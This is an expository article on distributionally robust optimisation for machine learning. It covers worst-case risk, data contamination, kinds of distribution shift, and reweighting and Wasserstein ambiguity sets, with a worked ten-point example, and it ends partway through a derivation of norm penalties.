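# Distributionally robust optimisation against outliers and covariate shift, and where it fails

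## How training data can mislead a model

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of choosing a model, or making any other decision based on data, when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average error on the training data, whereas DRO picks the one with the lowest worst-case error across a chosen set of distributions, usually those close to the training data. People have applied DRO to stock-keeping, investment portfolios and, more recently, machine-learning models that will be used in conditions unlike those in which their data was collected. Whether it helps depends a good deal on what is wrong with the data.

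### Average loss and worst-case loss

A loss function $\ell(\theta, z)$ assigns a penalty to a model's prediction on a data point $z$, where $\theta$ denotes the adjustable numbers that define the model. A data point is usually an input $x$ together with its correct output $y$. Squared loss, for instance, is the square of the gap between prediction and outcome, so an error of 4 incurs sixteen times the penalty of an error of 1. The expected loss of a model under a distribution $P$, written $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta, z)]$, is its average penalty over data points from $P$.

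What one wants is a low expected loss under the distribution that the model will meet in use. Nobody has that distribution. One has $n$ data points, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method of training, makes do with them:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, z_i)$$

This treats the sample as if it were the whole population. It replaces the true distribution with the empirical distribution, which puts probability $1/n$ on each of the $n$ observed points and none anywhere else. That is sensible if there are many points and they are drawn independently from the distribution the model will later face.

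*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the condition fails in several ways at once. A reward model learns from human preference judgements to score a language model's answers. The annotators cover only a small part of the possible prompts. They apply different criteria, and each may judge inconsistently over time. The trained model then has to score answers to prompts whose topics, style and language differ from those the annotators saw.

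DRO replaces the single empirical distribution with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions, the ambiguity set:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta, z)]$$

For a fixed model $\theta$, the inner maximum is the model's worst-case risk, meaning its highest expected loss under any distribution in $\mathcal{U}$. The outer minimum selects the model with the lowest worst-case risk. The order of the maximum and minimum matters because different models may have different worst distributions.

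Most of the difficulty lies in choosing $\mathcal{U}$. It usually contains every distribution within a given distance, called the radius, of the empirical one. At radius zero, it contains only the empirical distribution, and DRO is ERM. If the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, DRO becomes robust optimisation, an older method that prepares for the single worst outcome and ignores probabilities, as Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Guarding against every possible shift does not avoid the choice, because reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible from the training sample alone, as Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*.

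Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) predates machine learning's interest in it. Scarf (1958), in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, asked how much of an item to buy before knowing the demand, and chose the quantity that maximises the lowest expected profit across all demand distributions with a known mean and variance. The name "distributionally robust optimization" took hold after Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, allowed the mean and covariances to be uncertain too and showed how to solve such problems efficiently. Because very different distributions can share a mean and variance, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, instead used neighbourhoods of a reference distribution. DRO then spread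 to machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe how researchers found that popular penalties on model complexity can be interpreted as DRO.

### From the clean source to deployment

Suppose a clinic wants to predict how long patients take to recover. Several distributions stand between the patients' true recovery times and the model's predictions for next year's patients. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, arrange them in a chain:

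$$P_{0} \xrightarrow{\text{contamination}} P_{\text{train}} \xrightarrow{\text{sampling}} \widehat{P}_n \xrightarrow{\text{shift}} P_{\text{test}}$$

Here $P_0$ is the clean source distribution, $P_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution that generates the training data, $\widehat{P}_n$ is the empirical distribution of the $n$ training points, and $P_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution in deployment. A different kind of error can arise at each arrow.

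| Step | What can go wrong | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Clean source to training distribution | Corrupted data | Some clerks enter weeks where the form asks for days |
| Training distribution to finite sample | Sampling error | The 200 files on hand happen to include few elderly patients |
| Finite sample to deployment | Shift | The clinic opens a second site in a town with an older population |

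The last arrow marks the order of events, while the shift is the difference between $P_{\text{test}}$ and $P_0$. If the clinic's patients stay the same, there is no shift, even if the clerks' mistakes have made the training data very different from the patients.

The remedy for a fault in the data depends partly on when the fault arises. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates faults that arise before someone chooses a model from those that arise afterwards. Corruption comes before the choice, and the paper assigns it to robust statistics, the field that estimates quantities from samples containing outliers. Sampling error and shift do their damage afterwards, when the model is used on new cases, and the paper assigns these to DRO. The two approaches differ because DRO optimises for the worst data that may come, while robust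 statistics uses the most favourable account of the data already collected.

This division is clearer in theory than in practice, because the person who trains the model has only $\widehat{P}_n$, and strange records are not labelled with the arrow that produced them.

### How deployment can differ from training

The joint distribution of inputs and outputs is the product of $P(x)$, how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$, how the output depends on the input, and either can change.

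Under covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (covariates), $P(x)$, changes, but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same. The training data contains little evidence about what dark images look like.

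Under conditional shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input needs a different prediction. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from demographic information whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, the model was 70 per cent accurate there and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland. If people with the same recorded demographics have different chances of employment in the two states, some of the nine-point drop comes from conditional shift. But the two populations also differ in their make-up, which is a covariate shift, and one cannot tell from the drop alone how much each shift contributed.

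To separate changes in the inputs from changes in how outcomes depend on them, Cai and colleagues compare the model's losses under the two states' outcomes on a shared population, weighted towards kinds of people common in both. Any difference in loss on this population comes from how outcomes depend on the inputs, and the rest of the difference between the states comes from the inputs themselves. If Maryland merely has more of the people whose outcomes the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, giving such people more weight in training may be enough. If similar people have different outcomes in the two states, improving the model probably requires new labelled data from Maryland or an extra variable that accounts for the difference.

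The comparison works only where the inputs overlap. If a kind of person appears in Maryland but never in West Virginia, there is no West Virginian relation to compare with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that when training and deployment cover different inputs, the usual definition of conditional shift breaks down and one cannot estimate the shift from data.

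Subpopulation shift concerns groups. The same groups appear in training and in deployment, but in different proportions. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of data sets with naturally occurring shifts, write both distributions as mixtures of the same ingredients:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

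The distribution $P_d$ within each group $d$ stays fixed, and only the weights $q_d$ change. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies land use in satellite images, with world regions as the groups. Its accuracy was 55.3 per cent on images from the Americas and 32.8 per cent on images from Africa. On a test set with nine American images for every African one, its accuracy would be about 53 per cent. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 35 per cent, even though the model and the images within each region are the same. Koh and colleagues therefore judge such models by their accuracy on the worst group, which does not depend on the proportions. They use a separate term, domain generalisation, for deployment on groups that were absent from training, such as the patients of a new hospital.

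These categories overlap. A change in the proportions of groups is a covariate shift if the input shows which group it belongs to, as a satellite image may show its continent. Otherwise, the same change alters the relation between input and output, even though nothing has changed within any group.

ERM has no built-in defence against any of these shifts. Li, Mao and colleagues prove an upper limit on its excess loss in deployment that grows in direct proportion to the size of the shift, apart from sampling error and similar terms, and they construct an example in which the loss does grow this way. These results show how harmful a shift can be, but many shifts are harmless, and a model may even do better on the new distribution if easy cases become more common.

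### How training data become corrupted

Training contamination means that a fraction of the training data is corrupt while the deployment data are clean. The classical description comes from Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a paper of 1964 on estimating the centre of a distribution:

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1 - \varepsilon)\, P_{0} + \varepsilon H$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each training point has a 95 per cent chance of coming from the clean source and a 5 per cent chance of coming from $H$. Huber assumed the clean source was a normal distribution. $H$ is unknown, and may scatter points widely or put them all in one misleading place.

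In Huber's model, the bad points don't depend on which good points the sample contains. In the strong contamination model, which Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas use, an adversary inspects an entire clean sample drawn from $P_0$, then replaces a fraction $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of it with arbitrary points.

In a sample of 100 points with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, Huber's model makes about five points bad on average, and the other 95 or so are an ordinary random sample from the clean source. Under the strong model, the adversary can replace the five most informative points with misleading ones. If a minority group supplies five points or fewer, the adversary can remove it entirely, and no method can recover it from the sample alone. Real corruption is rarely this targeted, but a method that withstands the strong model does not depend on a guess about how the errors arose.

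In both models, most points stay unchanged. Rounding and measurement error, however, change nearly every point a little, and statisticians describe these errors by limiting how far the data may move on average.

In deployment contamination, the training data are clean but a fraction of the cases the model receives in deployment are arbitrary. For example, a roadside camera might work well for a year and then start sending an occasional garbled frame.

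### Ten data points

We can follow all of this by hand with a data set of ten outcomes and no inputs. Eight outcomes equal 0 and form group A, and the other two equal 4 and form group B. The model predicts the same number $\theta$ for every case, and the loss is squared loss.

The ten numbers could have arisen in several ways. Group B may be a real minority whose share will grow in deployment, which would be a subpopulation shift. Or every true outcome may be 0 and the two 4s typing errors, in which case the data look like Huber contamination with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an $H$ that always yields 4. Even if a fifth of all outcomes really equal 4, ten independent draws will miss group B by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

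ERM gives the same answer whichever history is true. The average loss of a prediction $\theta$ is

$$\frac{8\,\theta^2 + 2\,(4 - \theta)^2}{10} = \theta^2 - 1.6\,\theta + 3.2$$

and its slope, $2\theta - 1.6$, is zero at $\theta = 0.8$. This is the mean of the ten outcomes, as it always is when one predicts a single number under squared loss. The average loss there is 2.56. For group A the loss is only $0.8^2 = 0.64$, while for group B it is $3.2^2 = 10.24$, sixteen times as high. Group B makes up a fifth of the data and accounts for four fifths of the average loss.

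## Ambiguity sets that reweight the training data

At the ERM prediction of 0.8, group B's loss is sixteen times group A's, so any distribution with a larger share of group B has a higher expected loss. One way to guard against such distributions is to keep the ten observed outcomes and change only their weights.

Let $q_i$ be the weight on training point $i$. Weights are never negative and add up to 1, and ERM sets every one of them to $1/n$. An f-divergence measures how far the weights depart from equality, using the ratio $nq_i$ of each point's weight to its ordinary weight:

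$$D_f(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(nq_i)$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$, so equal weights have a divergence of zero. The f-divergence ball of radius $\rho$ contains every set of weights with $D_f(q) \le \rho$. Writing $\ell_i$ for the model's loss on point $i$, the worst-case risk is

$$\max_{q} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_f(q) \le \rho$$

Blanchet and colleagues describe this maximisation as an adversary reweighting the sample within a budget, which is the radius. The adversary cannot alter an outcome or add a data point.

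Each weight applies to a whole data point, input and output together, so reweighting can change the relation between the two. If two of the clinic's patients have identical files but one recovered more slowly, shifting weight to the slower one represents a population in which such patients usually recover slowly, which is a conditional shift. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that this makes the approach more conservative than methods that allow only the inputs to shift.

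### KL, chi-squared and CVaR

The choice of $f$ determines how the adversary reweights the training data within its budget. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) derives the worst-case weights for the three common cases. In the table, $(x)_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise.

| Ambiguity set | $f(t)$ | Worst-case weight of point $i$ |
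|---|---|---|
| KL | $t \log t - t + 1$ | Proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$ |
| Chi-squared | $\tfrac12 (t-1)^2$ | Proportional to $(\ell_i - \eta)_+$ |
| CVaR at level $a$ | $0$ if $t \le 1/a$, infinite otherwise | $1/(an)$ on the worst fraction $a$, zero on the rest |

The numbers $\lambda$ and $\eta$ depend on the losses and the radius. Some papers leave out the factor $\tfrac12$ in the chi-squared divergence, so the same ambiguity set has twice the radius in those papers.

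Under KL, weights grow exponentially with the loss. At $\theta = 0.8$ the two groups' losses differ by 9.6, so with $\lambda = 9.6$ each 4 weighs $e \approx 2.7$ times as much as each 0, and group B's share rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Halving $\lambda$ squares that ratio and takes the share to 65 per cent. If the adversary pays a price of $\lambda$ per unit of divergence instead of facing a fixed limit, the worst case has a closed form:

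$$\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\right)$$

This is close to the average loss when $\lambda$ is large and close to the single highest loss when $\lambda$ is small. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study the same kind of exponential tilting with either sign. The worst-case version corresponds to the sign that increases the influence of outliers, and the opposite sign reduces it.

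Chi-squared weights increase linearly with the loss above the threshold $\eta$. In the example, a radius of $1/8$ gives a threshold of $-5.12$. Each 4 then has a weight of 0.2 and each 0 a weight of 0.075, so group B's share is again 40 per cent. The threshold rises with the radius. At radius 2 it reaches 0.64, the loss of group A, so group A's weight falls to zero.

CVaR's weights depend on the ranking of the losses, not their size. At level 20 per cent, no point may have more than five times its ordinary weight, so in a sample of ten, the two points with the largest losses get a weight of one half each and the other eight get none. Duchi and Namkoong explain that this set of allowed weightings is equivalent to the set of all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $a$ of the data, and CVaR is the average loss of the worst of them.

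### The dual form and its threshold

Finding the worst weights looks like a problem with $n$ unknowns, but for CVaR one unknown is enough. Take any weights that respect the cap of $1/(an)$, and any number $\eta$. Because the weights add up to 1, subtracting $\eta$ from every loss and adding it back changes nothing:

$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i = \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i - \eta)$$

Dropping the negative terms can only increase the right-hand side. So can raising every remaining weight to the cap:

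$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i \;\le\; \eta + \sum_i q_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{an}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+$$

The last expression is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case risk, whatever $\eta$ is. Now let $\eta$ be the loss at the edge of the worst fraction $a$. Put the full $1/(an)$ on every point with a loss above $\eta$, nothing on points below it, and whatever weight remains on points exactly at $\eta$. The dropped terms then had no weight, and the raised weights were already at the cap, so both inequalities become equalities. Hence

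$$\text{CVaR}_a(\theta) = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{an}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \right\}$$

This dual form replaces DRO's minimum over models of a maximum over distributions with a single minimisation over $\theta$ and $\eta$, much like ordinary training with one extra parameter. Losses below the threshold $\eta$ contribute nothing to the objective.

In the running example with $a = 0.2$, the worst two points are the 4s if $\theta$ is below 2 and any two of the 0s if $\theta$ is above 2. The worst-case risk is therefore the larger of $(4-\theta)^2$ and $\theta^2$. As $\theta$ rises from 0 to 4, the first falls and the second grows, so their maximum is smallest where they are equal, at $\theta = 2$, which is the CVaR solution.

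| | ERM | CVaR at 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.8 | 2 |
| Average loss | 2.56 | 4 |
| Group A loss | 0.64 | 4 |
| Group B loss | 10.24 | 4 |

Group B improves by 6.24 per case and group A worsens by 3.36, but group A has four times as many members, so the average gets worse. Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the 4s came from. If they are typing errors, training has moved the prediction further from the true value of 0.

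The level has a limited effect on the solution. At 50 per cent, the cap lets group B have a share of 40 per cent, and the solution is 1.6. At 40 per cent, the share reaches one half and the solution reaches 2. Lowering the level further does not change the solution, because any move towards 4 would make the 0s the worst points. Duchi and Namkoong prove a version of this for noisy outcomes in many dimensions. As the level falls to zero, the CVaR solution approaches the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the group means, even though the method does not use group labels.

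Similar dual forms exist for other divergences. The Cressie-Read family has one divergence for each number $k > 1$:

$$f_k(t) = \frac{t^k - kt + k - 1}{k(k-1)}$$

Chi-squared is the case $k = 2$, and KL is the limit as $k$ falls to 1. With $k_* = k/(k-1)$, the worst-case risk is

$$\min_{\eta} \left\{ \big(1 + k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - \eta)_+^{k_*} \right)^{1/k_*} + \eta \right\}$$

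Again only losses above a threshold count, but they enter through the power $k_*$. This power is 2 for chi-squared and grows without limit as $k$ approaches 1, so the largest losses increasingly dominate. CVaR is the opposite extreme, with $k$ infinite and $k_* = 1$. At a fixed radius, a smaller $k$ gives a larger ball and a more cautious model.

Duchi and Namkoong tested this on simulated data, training linear classifiers on 100 points and then gradually rotating the rule that generated the labels. With no rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. Under large rotations the order reversed, and the most cautious model, with $k = 1.5$, did best. The test is harsh because the largest rotation turns the rule into its exact opposite. A model that was only less confident in its predictions would also have a lower loss there, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the robust models had learned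 anything that holds under both rules.

### One gradient step

Gradient descent improves a model by repeatedly moving its parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For DRO, each step first computes every point's loss under the current model, then finds the worst-case weights $q_i^*$ for those losses, and finally moves the parameters using the weighted gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^* \, \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

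The step size is $\gamma$. ERM takes the same step with every weight equal to $1/n$. Finding the weights takes little compute, since it involves sorting the losses for CVaR and searching for the threshold for chi-squared.

In the running example, the ERM gradient is zero when the prediction is 0.8. From there, CVaR at 20 per cent puts all the weight on the two 4s, whose gradient is $2(0.8 - 4) = -6.4$. With a step size of $\gamma = 0.1$, the prediction moves to 1.44, then to 1.95, and then past 2 to 2.36. The 0s are now the worst points, so the next step goes back down. With a fixed step size the prediction keeps jumping from one side of 2 to the other, so the steps have to shrink for it to converge.

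Large models learn from small random batches, which give biased estimates of the DRO objective but not of the ERM objective. The worst fifth of a batch has, on average, a lower loss than the worst fifth of the whole data set, because some batches miss the worst points. In the example, with $\theta = 0.8$ and random batches of five, the average batch CVaR is about 7.1, against 10.24 for the full data. Levy and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks as batches grow. In their experiments on digit and photograph classification, it was negligible even for some batches as small as ten, and their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than full-data training.

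Optimising the dual form avoids the bias by adjusting the model and the threshold together, one random point at a time. At a CVaR level of 20 per cent, a point with a loss above the threshold changes the model and raises the threshold by four units, while a point below it lowers the threshold by one unit and does not change the model. The threshold settles where about one point in five has a loss above it.

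### Small radii and the spread of the losses

For a small chi-squared ball, the worst-case risk has a simple formula. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive it by writing each weight as $q_i = 1/n + u_i$, where the changes $u_i$ add up to zero. Let $\bar\ell$ be the average loss and $s$ the standard deviation of the losses across the training points. Since the changes cancel out, subtracting $\bar\ell$ from every loss makes no difference to their effect:

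$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i = \bar\ell + \sum_i u_i (\ell_i - \bar\ell)$$

In terms of the changes, the chi-squared limit is $\sum_i u_i^2 \le 2\rho/n$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the product of the two lengths, which gives

$$\sum_i u_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}} \cdot \sqrt{n s^2} = \sqrt{2\rho}\; s$$

Equality holds when the changes are proportional to $\ell_i - \bar\ell$. The worst-case risk and the weights that attain it are therefore

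$$\bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho}\; s, \qquad q_i = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{s}\right)$$

The formula is exact as long as none of these weights is negative. For larger radii it is only an upper limit.

At $\theta = 0.8$ the average loss in the example is 2.56 and the standard deviation is 3.84. A radius of $\rho = 1/8$ gives $\sqrt{2\rho} = 1/2$, so the worst-case risk is $2.56 + 1.92 = 4.48$. Each 4 has a loss two standard deviations above the average, which doubles its weight to 0.2. Each 0 has a loss half a standard deviation below the average, which cuts its weight by a quarter to 0.075. The earlier threshold calculation gave the same weights. The formula is exact for radii up to 2.

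Other smooth divergences behave in the same way near equal weights, because there only the curvature of $f$ matters. Replacing $f(t)$ by $\tfrac12 f''(1)(t-1)^2$ gives

$$\bar\ell + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{f''(1)}}\; s + O(\rho)$$

where $O(\rho)$ stands for an error at most proportional to the radius. Blanchet and colleagues credit this expansion to Lam, in 2016, and to Duchi and Namkoong. KL and chi-squared both have $f''(1) = 1$, so for small radii they give nearly the same worst-case risk. CVaR has no such expansion because its $f$ is flat around 1.

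To a first approximation, DRO with a small radius is ERM with a penalty on uneven losses. It can give a slightly higher average loss in return for less spread. A point's weight depends only on how far its loss is above the average, so DRO can amplify bad data. If the model predicts two patients equally badly, they get the same extra weight, even if one belongs to a neglected minority and a clerk recorded the other's recovery time in the wrong units.

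A strong enough direct penalty on the standard deviation gives the best-predicted points negative weights, so making the model worse on those points would improve its score. DRO prevents this by requiring weights of zero or more. It also keeps the problem convex whenever the loss is convex, so that any local minimum is a global one, which a direct penalty does not do. In Duchi and Namkoong's classification experiments, DRO improved performance on rare classes and slightly worsened it on common ones.

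### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

The operator of a speech recogniser may suspect that it works badly for some accents without knowing which users have them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed that a reweighting ball can still limit the loss of every group, provided that one knows a lower bound on the size of the smallest. Suppose every group contains at least a fraction $a$ of the training data. Then

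$$\text{worst group's loss} \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_a(\theta) \;\le\; \text{chi-squared risk with radius } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac1a - 1\right)$$

The first inequality follows from the cap on CVaR's weights. The average loss of a group that makes up a fraction $p$ of the data is a weighted sum, with weight $1/(pn)$ on each member and zero on all other data points. Since $p$ is at least $a$, these weights are at most $1/(an)$, so they satisfy the cap. CVaR is the highest weighted loss that any allowed weights produce, so it is at least the group's average loss.

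For the second inequality, let $t_i = nq_i$ for any weights $q_i$ that respect the cap. The $t_i$ average 1, and none exceeds $1/a$. So $t_i^2$ is at most $t_i/a$, and the average of the squares is at most $1/a$. The chi-squared divergence is half the amount by which that average exceeds 1, so it is at most $\tfrac12(1/a - 1)$. All weights allowed under CVaR therefore lie inside the chi-squared ball, so the maximum over the ball is at least as large as the CVaR.

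Levy and colleagues use this calculation for a related objective, and it gives a smaller radius than the fairness papers use. Hashimoto and colleagues proved their bound with a radius of $\tfrac12(1/a - 1)^2$, in the convention used here. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) kept that radius and placed CVaR in the middle of the chain, and *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) restates the chain for finite samples. The difference can be large for small groups. With $a = 0.2$, the squared version gives a radius of 8 instead of 2. In the running example, putting all the weight on one of the ten points gives a divergence of only 4.5, so a ball of radius 8 contains every possible weighting, and DRO would minimise the largest loss.

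The bound is useful when losses differ more between groups than within them, as Hashimoto and colleagues note. With groups A and B it is exact at $\theta = 0.8$, where CVaR at 20 per cent is 10.24, the same as group B's loss. Suppose instead that the groups that matter are two clinics, each with four of the 0s and one of the 4s. At the same $\theta$, both clinics have a loss of 2.56, while CVaR at 50 per cent is 4.48. Minimising CVaR would then move the prediction to 1.6 and raise the loss at both clinics to 3.2, even though the bound would still hold.

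It also fails for groups that make up less than a fraction $a$ of the data. At $\theta = 1.6$, CVaR at 50 per cent is 3.84, but group B, with a fifth of the data, has a loss of 5.76. Without labels it is hard to tell the size of the smallest group, and choosing a very low $a$ to be safe puts more weight on a few extreme points.

### Inputs that are missing from the data

All of these methods only reweight the training points. Giving any weight to a point with probability zero in the training data makes the ratio infinite. Under KL, chi-squared and CVaR, the divergence is then infinite too, so no ball of finite radius contains a distribution that gives weight to the new point. In the running example, every distribution in these balls gives zero probability to an outcome of 6, or even 4.1.

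Some f-divergences do allow new points. Kuhn and colleagues show that an f-divergence excludes them exactly when $f(t)$ grows faster than in proportion to $t$. It does for KL and chi-squared, but not for total variation, where $f(t)$ is half the distance between $t$ and 1, or for Burg entropy, which is KL with the two distributions swapped. Much of the literature excludes new points even for these last two, by restricting the ball to distributions on the observed points. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, observe that under Burg entropy the amount of probability that can move to a new point depends on the radius but not on how extreme the point is, so an outcome of 4 million can receive as much probability as an outcome of 4.1.

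This happens because an f-divergence compares the probability of each value separately and ignores how close the values are to each other. Gao and Kleywegt give the example of a photograph from a camera that loses contrast, so that blacks come out somewhat grey and whites somewhat dull. They compare how often each shade occurs in the photograph, in the true scene and in a version too dark to make out. The KL divergence from the photograph is 5.05 for the true scene and 2.33 for the dark version. Any KL ball around the photograph that contains the true scene therefore also contains the dark version, even though every shade in the true scene is close to one in the photograph.

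For covariate shift, the limit matters most when the model is deployed on kinds of input that are absent from the training data. A reweighting ball can prepare the model for a town with many more elderly patients if the clinic's 200 files include a few. If they include none, raising the radius only allows more weight to shift among the younger patients.

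## Ambiguity sets that move data points or fix only moments

A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with patients older than any in the clinic's files, because its adversary can alter the data points. It may turn a 70-year-old's file into an 80-year-old's, and larger changes add more to the Wasserstein distance.

### Transport cost

Kuhn and colleagues picture a probability distribution as a pile of sand. Turning one pile into another takes a transport plan $\pi$, which states how much sand goes from each place $z'$ to each place $z$. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand travels under the cheapest plan:

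$$W_1(Q, \widehat{P}_n) = \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[d(z, z')]$$

Here $d(z, z')$ is the distance between two data points. The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution $Q$ with $W_1(Q, \widehat{P}_n) \le \rho$, including those that put probability where no data point lies.

In the running example, changing one of the 4s to 4.1 moves a tenth of the probability by 0.1, so the new distribution is at a distance of 0.01 from the original. Changing it to 6 gives a distance of 0.2, and changing it to 4 million gives about 400,000. The ball also contains reweightings, but their distance from the original depends on how far apart the groups are. Raising group B's share from 20 to 40 per cent means moving two of the 0s to 4, which gives a distance of 0.8.

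Gao and Kleywegt computed a Wasserstein distance of 30.7 from the low-contrast photograph to the true scene and 84.0 to the version too dark to make out. A Wasserstein ball around the photograph can therefore contain the true scene without the dark version, which no KL ball could do.

The modeller has to choose the distance $d$. At the clinic, that means deciding how many years of age count as much as one point of blood pressure, which determines which changes count as small. Raising the distance to a power $p$ before averaging, then taking the $p$-th root of the average, gives the Wasserstein distance of order $p$. With order 2, one long move counts for more than several short ones of the same total length.

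### The price of moving a point

The worst-case risk is now a maximum over infinitely many distributions, but a single extra number again makes it manageable. Let $\lambda \ge 0$ be a price per unit of transport cost. For any $Q$ in the ball, with $\pi$ as its cheapest plan, subtracting the payment and adding it back changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, z)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(\theta, z) - \lambda\, d(z, z')^p\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(z, z')^p\big]$$

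The last term is at most $\lambda \rho^p$, because $Q$ lies in the ball. In the first term, all the probability starts from training points, and no destination is better for the adversary than the one where loss minus payment is highest. This gives an upper limit on the worst-case risk for every price. Gao and Kleywegt proved, under mild conditions on the loss, that the lowest of these limits is exact:

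$$\max_{W_p(Q, \widehat{P}_n) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, z)] = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda \rho^p + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \sup_z \big[ \ell(\theta, z) - \lambda\, d(z, z_i)^p \big] \right\}$$

The adversary can therefore deal with each training point separately. If a worst-case distribution exists, there is one supported on at most $n + 1$ points. It moves each training point to a single new location, except perhaps one point whose mass is split between two locations.

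Take the ten outcomes with squared loss, a prediction of 0.8, order 2 and a radius of 0.5. An outcome $y$ moves to the $y'$ that maximises

$$(y' - 0.8)^2 - \lambda (y' - y)^2$$

For any multiplier $\lambda$ above 1, the move that maximises the penalised loss is $(y - 0.8)/(\lambda - 1)$, so each outcome moves away from the prediction in proportion to its error. The radius constraint gives $\lambda = 4.2$. The 4s then move to 5 and the 0s to $-0.25$, and the average squared movement is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.0625 = 0.25$, which equals the square of the radius. The worst-case risk is 4.41, compared with an average loss of 2.56.

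At any other prediction, the same calculation gives a worst-case risk of

$$\left(\sqrt{\text{average loss}} + \rho\right)^2$$

The DRO objective is lowest where the average loss is lowest. The DRO prediction is therefore 0.8 at every radius, the same as under ERM, whereas CVaR moved it to 2. A larger radius raises the reported risk but does not change the model.

The order of the Wasserstein distance has to suit the loss. With order 1, the penalty for moving a data point grows in proportion to the distance moved, while squared loss grows with the square of that distance. However heavily the penalty is weighted, a long enough move therefore raises the loss by more than the penalty. If outcomes can take any value, the worst-case risk is then infinite for every positive radius.

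### When DRO becomes a norm penalty

For linear models, the worst case often reduces to a familiar formula. Suppose the model predicts $\theta^\top x$, the loss is a convex function $L$ of the error $\theta^\top x - y$, and the ambiguity set allows changes to $x$ but not to $y$. Suppose also that $L$ is Lipschitz with constant $K$, meaning that it never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the error. Absolute loss has $K = 1$, but squared loss has no such constant.

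Moving an input by a distance $t$ changes the prediction by at most $t\,\|\theta\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is the largest change that a move of length 1 can cause. This move therefore raises the loss by at most $K t\, \|\theta\|_*$. Since the average move is at most $\rho$, the average loss rises by at most $\rho K \|\theta\|_*$.

The adversary can get as close to this limit as it likes. It takes a small share $s$ of one data point's probability and moves it a distance of $n\rho/s$, which uses the whole budget. As $s$ shrinks the destination recedes, and the loss climbs at its steepest rate for nearly the whole journey. Hence

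$$\max_{W_1(Q, \widehat{P}_n) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta^\top x_i - y_i) + \rho K \|\theta\|_*$$

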